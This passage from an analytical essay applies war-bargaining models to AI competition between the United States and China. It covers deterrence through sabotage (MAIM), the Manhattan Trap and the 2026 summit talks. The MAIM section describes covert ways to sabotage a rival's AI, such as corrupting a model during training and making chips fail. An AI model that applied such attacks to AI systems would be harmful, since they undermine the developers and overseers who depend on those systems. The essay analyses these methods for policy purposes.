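where *c* is what war would cost the follower, measured in years of enjoying the whole territory, and *δ* is how much it values next year's benefits compared with this year's. If *c* is 2 and *δ* is 0.9, the leader takes 2% a year, and a follower that began with half has nothing left after 25 years. If war would cost ten years' benefits, the slices grow to 10% and the follower lasts five years. A more patient follower gives up less each year. With *c* back at 2 and *δ* at 0.95, it would last a century.

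If small gains greatly improve the leader's odds of winning, a state that starts well behind loses almost everything. But if extra territory adds little to a state's chance of winning, concessions stop at a stable division and neither side disappears. A secure second-strike force should have a similar effect, because a follower that has lost markets and allies can still destroy the leader's cities.

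Fearon found that this peaceful retreat could realistically break down in two ways. The disputed object may be impossible to divide, or one more concession may sharply improve the leader's odds of winning a war, as when an army gains the far bank of a river. Both sides would be better off if the leader could commit to not exploiting that jump, but it would have a strong incentive to break its promise afterwards. For AI, the jump might come when the leader's systems can find submarines, or when they start improving themselves faster than rivals can copy them.

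### When the balance shifts too fast

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) treats such a jump as one case of a wider commitment problem. A declining state can fight now, while its chances are good, or bargain later from a weaker position. The rising state can offer concessions to avoid war, but it can't credibly promise to accept less in future than it could then win by fighting.

Suppose that the rising state's chance of winning is *p* today and *p* + Δ after the shift, and that war destroys a share *k* of everything in dispute. If the falling state fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*) a year. If it waits, the rising state will insist on at least (*p* + Δ)(1 − *k*), so the falling state can keep no more than the rest. When both states care a great deal about the future, the falling state prefers war if

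Δ(1 − *k*) > *k*.

If war destroys 10%, the falling state will fight over a sudden shift of more than about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning. At 25%, the threshold is 33 points. At 50% or more, no shift is large enough, because the chance of winning can't rise by more than 100 points.

The shift also has to be quick. In the example below, the falling state's chance of winning drops from 60% to 30%, and both sides value next year's benefits at 95% of this year's. The figures are the falling state's average share of everything in dispute.

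| Falling state's choice | War destroys 10% | War destroys 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Accept the best credible offer, if the shift takes one year | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Accept the best credible offer, if the shift takes ten years | 0.62 | 0.79 |

When war destroys 10%, the one-year shift leads to war but the ten-year shift need not, even though the falling state ends up equally weak in both. The slow shift gives the rising state several years to make generous concessions. When war destroys half, the falling state can tolerate even the one-year shift. Nuclear weapons make war more destructive, so they widen the range of shifts a rival will accept, which helps an AI leader.

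But the rival may have less destructive options than all-out war. Suppose that sabotaging the leader's data centres carries a 4% chance of starting a war that destroys half of everything, and does little other damage. The expected destruction is then 2%, so by the same rule a shift of just over two points would justify the attack. This rough estimate makes sabotage look too attractive, because war in Powell's model settles the dispute for good, whereas a damaged data centre may be running again within months.

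An advantage from striking first has the same effect as a fast shift in power, because waiting gives the advantage to the opponent. AI that made surprise attacks more effective could therefore make war more likely even between equally powerful states.

Powell also describes how a state can choose war without any shift in power, if it finds fighting once cheaper than paying for deterrence forever. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. He never attacked, and the United States paid for deterrence for nearly four more decades. An AI follower might face the same choice if it had to keep rebuilding its submarines and networks to stay ahead of the leader's sensors and hackers.

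### Japan in 1941 and China's first bomb

In July 1941 Japan occupied southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japanese assets, which soon cut off Japan's supply of American oil. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had enough in stock for roughly two years. It attacked Pearl Harbor that December, when its navy was about 70% as large as the American one. Japanese planners expected that ratio to fall to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944, as American shipyards finished new warships.

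The timing of Japan's attack fits Powell's condition well, because Japan's strength would have declined quickly if it had waited, but the decision to fight at all fits less well. Japan's economy was about a fifth the size of America's, and many of its leaders doubted they could win a long war. They hoped the United States would lose heart and settle. Japan could have withdrawn from Indochina and China, as Washington demanded, but its leaders considered that intolerable.

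The 1941 embargo was dangerous partly because it gave Japan a deadline. American chip controls don't give China one, since the chips it has already bought keep working and it can make, rent or smuggle others. An AI leader would come closer to repeating the embargo if it cut off hosted models that a rival couldn't replace. Unlike Japan, the rival would also have a nuclear deterrent, and having one made retreat easier for Soviet leaders.

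The United States faced the opposite choice in 1963, when it was the stronger state and China was about to build a bomb. President John F. Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials studied air strikes and covert sabotage, but a State Department analysis concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would change the military balance very little. It also found that an attack might miss some facilities and delay the programme by only a few years.

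In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the next month. In Powell's terms, they judged the shift too small to justify an attack. In late August, American intelligence had thought a test unlikely before the end of the year, because analysts expected a plutonium bomb and didn't know that China had enough enriched uranium.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

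Hendrycks and colleagues cite the debate over China's bomb as a precedent for the sabotage they expect between AI powers. They argue that a state's bid for dominance would alarm its rivals whether the state kept control of its AI or lost it. In their view, every state would know that rivals would sabotage such a project, so it would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

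Their proposed ladder of escalation begins with spying on developers. The next step is covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable, so the victim might not notice the interference. The higher steps are open cyberattacks on power and cooling, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against other targets. They doubt that a leader could protect itself by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars.

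States would need to maintain MAIM, and Hendrycks and colleagues want them to make their escalation ladders clear, put large data centres far from cities and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They suggest that AI inspectors could eventually check a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing its secrets.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that MAIM has an observability problem. Analysts can count cooling units in satellite images, as Epoch AI did at Horinger, but the images can't show what a model can do or whether its developers have found a much better algorithm. A government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The United States misjudged a bomb programme in 1964 even though the test site was visible, and AI research should be harder to assess.

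Even a rival that could see the leader's project clearly would have to decide when to act. Every government would recognise a nuclear attack as a distinct event, but AI improves in many steps, and the same data centre may train a new model and serve hospitals. Washington and Beijing have not agreed which step would justify sabotage. As with nuclear red lines, the leader would know from a high threshold how far it could safely go, while a low one would mean the rival attacking ordinary commercial research.

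MAIM also requires more of a government than mutual assured destruction does, because the government has to attack a nuclear power in peacetime to prevent something that may never happen, rather than retaliate after a catastrophe. Covert sabotage is the most plausible form of attack, and the Volt Typhoon intrusions suggest that China can keep access to American power networks for years. But if the leader can't explain why a training run failed, it won't know that a rival wants it to stop. Covert sabotage mostly delays the leader, so it works better as denial than as deterrence.

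Researchers disagree widely about how likely such attacks are. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a group led by RAND's Zachary Burdette at the low end. The record so far supports the low estimates when the lead is only a few months, but no follower has yet had to decide how to respond to a lead of several years.

### The trap for the leader

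*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) directs a similar argument at the leader. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true and China knows it, China has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The United States could avoid an attack only if China didn't understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or China thought it could win the race itself. The first condition contradicts the case for racing, the second is unlikely for such a large project, and the third means that American victory is far from assured.

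They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual alternative, a prisoner's dilemma, with illustrative payoffs. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so racing is the better choice whatever the other does.

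The danger of war, or of losing control of the AI, could make racing alone worth less than mutual restraint. If racing alone is worth only 1, a state should hold back when it is more than 50% sure that its rival will. If it is worth 2.5, the state needs to be 80% sure. Verification can raise this confidence.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, when companies use the same kinds of chips to develop their strongest models and to sell AI services. Their argument about war applies only if AI brings a sudden military leap. If progress is gradual, they expect other states to keep up, in which case neither racing nor attacking would make much sense.

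### How a leader might reassure its rivals

The leader could reassure a rival most directly by bargaining over the shift in power itself. It could slow its AI programme or sell the rival enough chips to keep the gap small, but it would then give up much of the lead it wanted to use.

Patell and Guest examine a less demanding promise, which they call restraint. The leader would keep its AI but commit never to use it to threaten another country's survival. They write about the United States, but China would face the same difficulties if it led.

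The leader may not keep a promise made today once it is far stronger. Breaking a public pledge damages a government's reputation, but a state that expects to dominate its rivals might consider that damage minor. The leader's intentions can also change, either because power makes its officials more ambitious or through an election, since even an honest president can't commit a successor.

Reassurance is easier when the rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 20% chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is 5%. Reassurance that lowered the 20% to 10% would cut the combined risk to 2.5%, which might be enough to make an attack unattractive. The reassurance would also need to last only until China caught up.

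Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, and changing who within the government can use the most powerful systems and under what procedures. They think the most promising measures are those that would make an attack on another state's survival difficult or impossible, but these are also the most speculative. A rival would have to check that the leader had no second system without the safeguards, and MAIM has the same observability problem.

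A rival may also react to what private companies do and say. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as evidence of American state power. Beijing may therefore pay attention when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of using AI to secure an "eternal 1991". Katzke and Futerman cite that passage as a reason for rivals to worry.

Restraint of this kind would still allow sanctions, chip controls and pressure in disputed waters. A rival that thinks the gains from these measures will add up to domination has little reason to trust a promise that covers only the final step. The leader would probably have to limit some of these measures too, starting with whatever makes its lead grow fastest. In the growth models, that is mainly denying rivals chips and access to technology.

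### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House on 24 September 2026. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote the next day in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

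The two governments then published nearly matching texts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. China's State Council confirmed both but kept the term "AI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which also differ on whether the next exchange would be "by" or "in" November. The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

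The November talks in Shenzhen produced less in writing. Trump said the two countries needed some joint guardrails for AI but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

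Joe Biden and Xi had put a narrower commitment in writing in November 2024, when both governments said humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, but holding either government to it is harder.

Neither the September texts nor the reported understanding in Shenzhen limits either country's lead, provides for inspections or specifies how the leading country would use its advantage. The American rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so Washington was trying to widen its lead while it discussed guardrails.

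The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a large American data centre failed during a crisis over Taiwan, US officials could ask Beijing what it knew before deciding that China had attacked. But Beijing would deny sabotage whether or not it was responsible. The channel would be more useful if the two countries had already exchanged technical evidence about real accidents and had some experience of when to believe each other.
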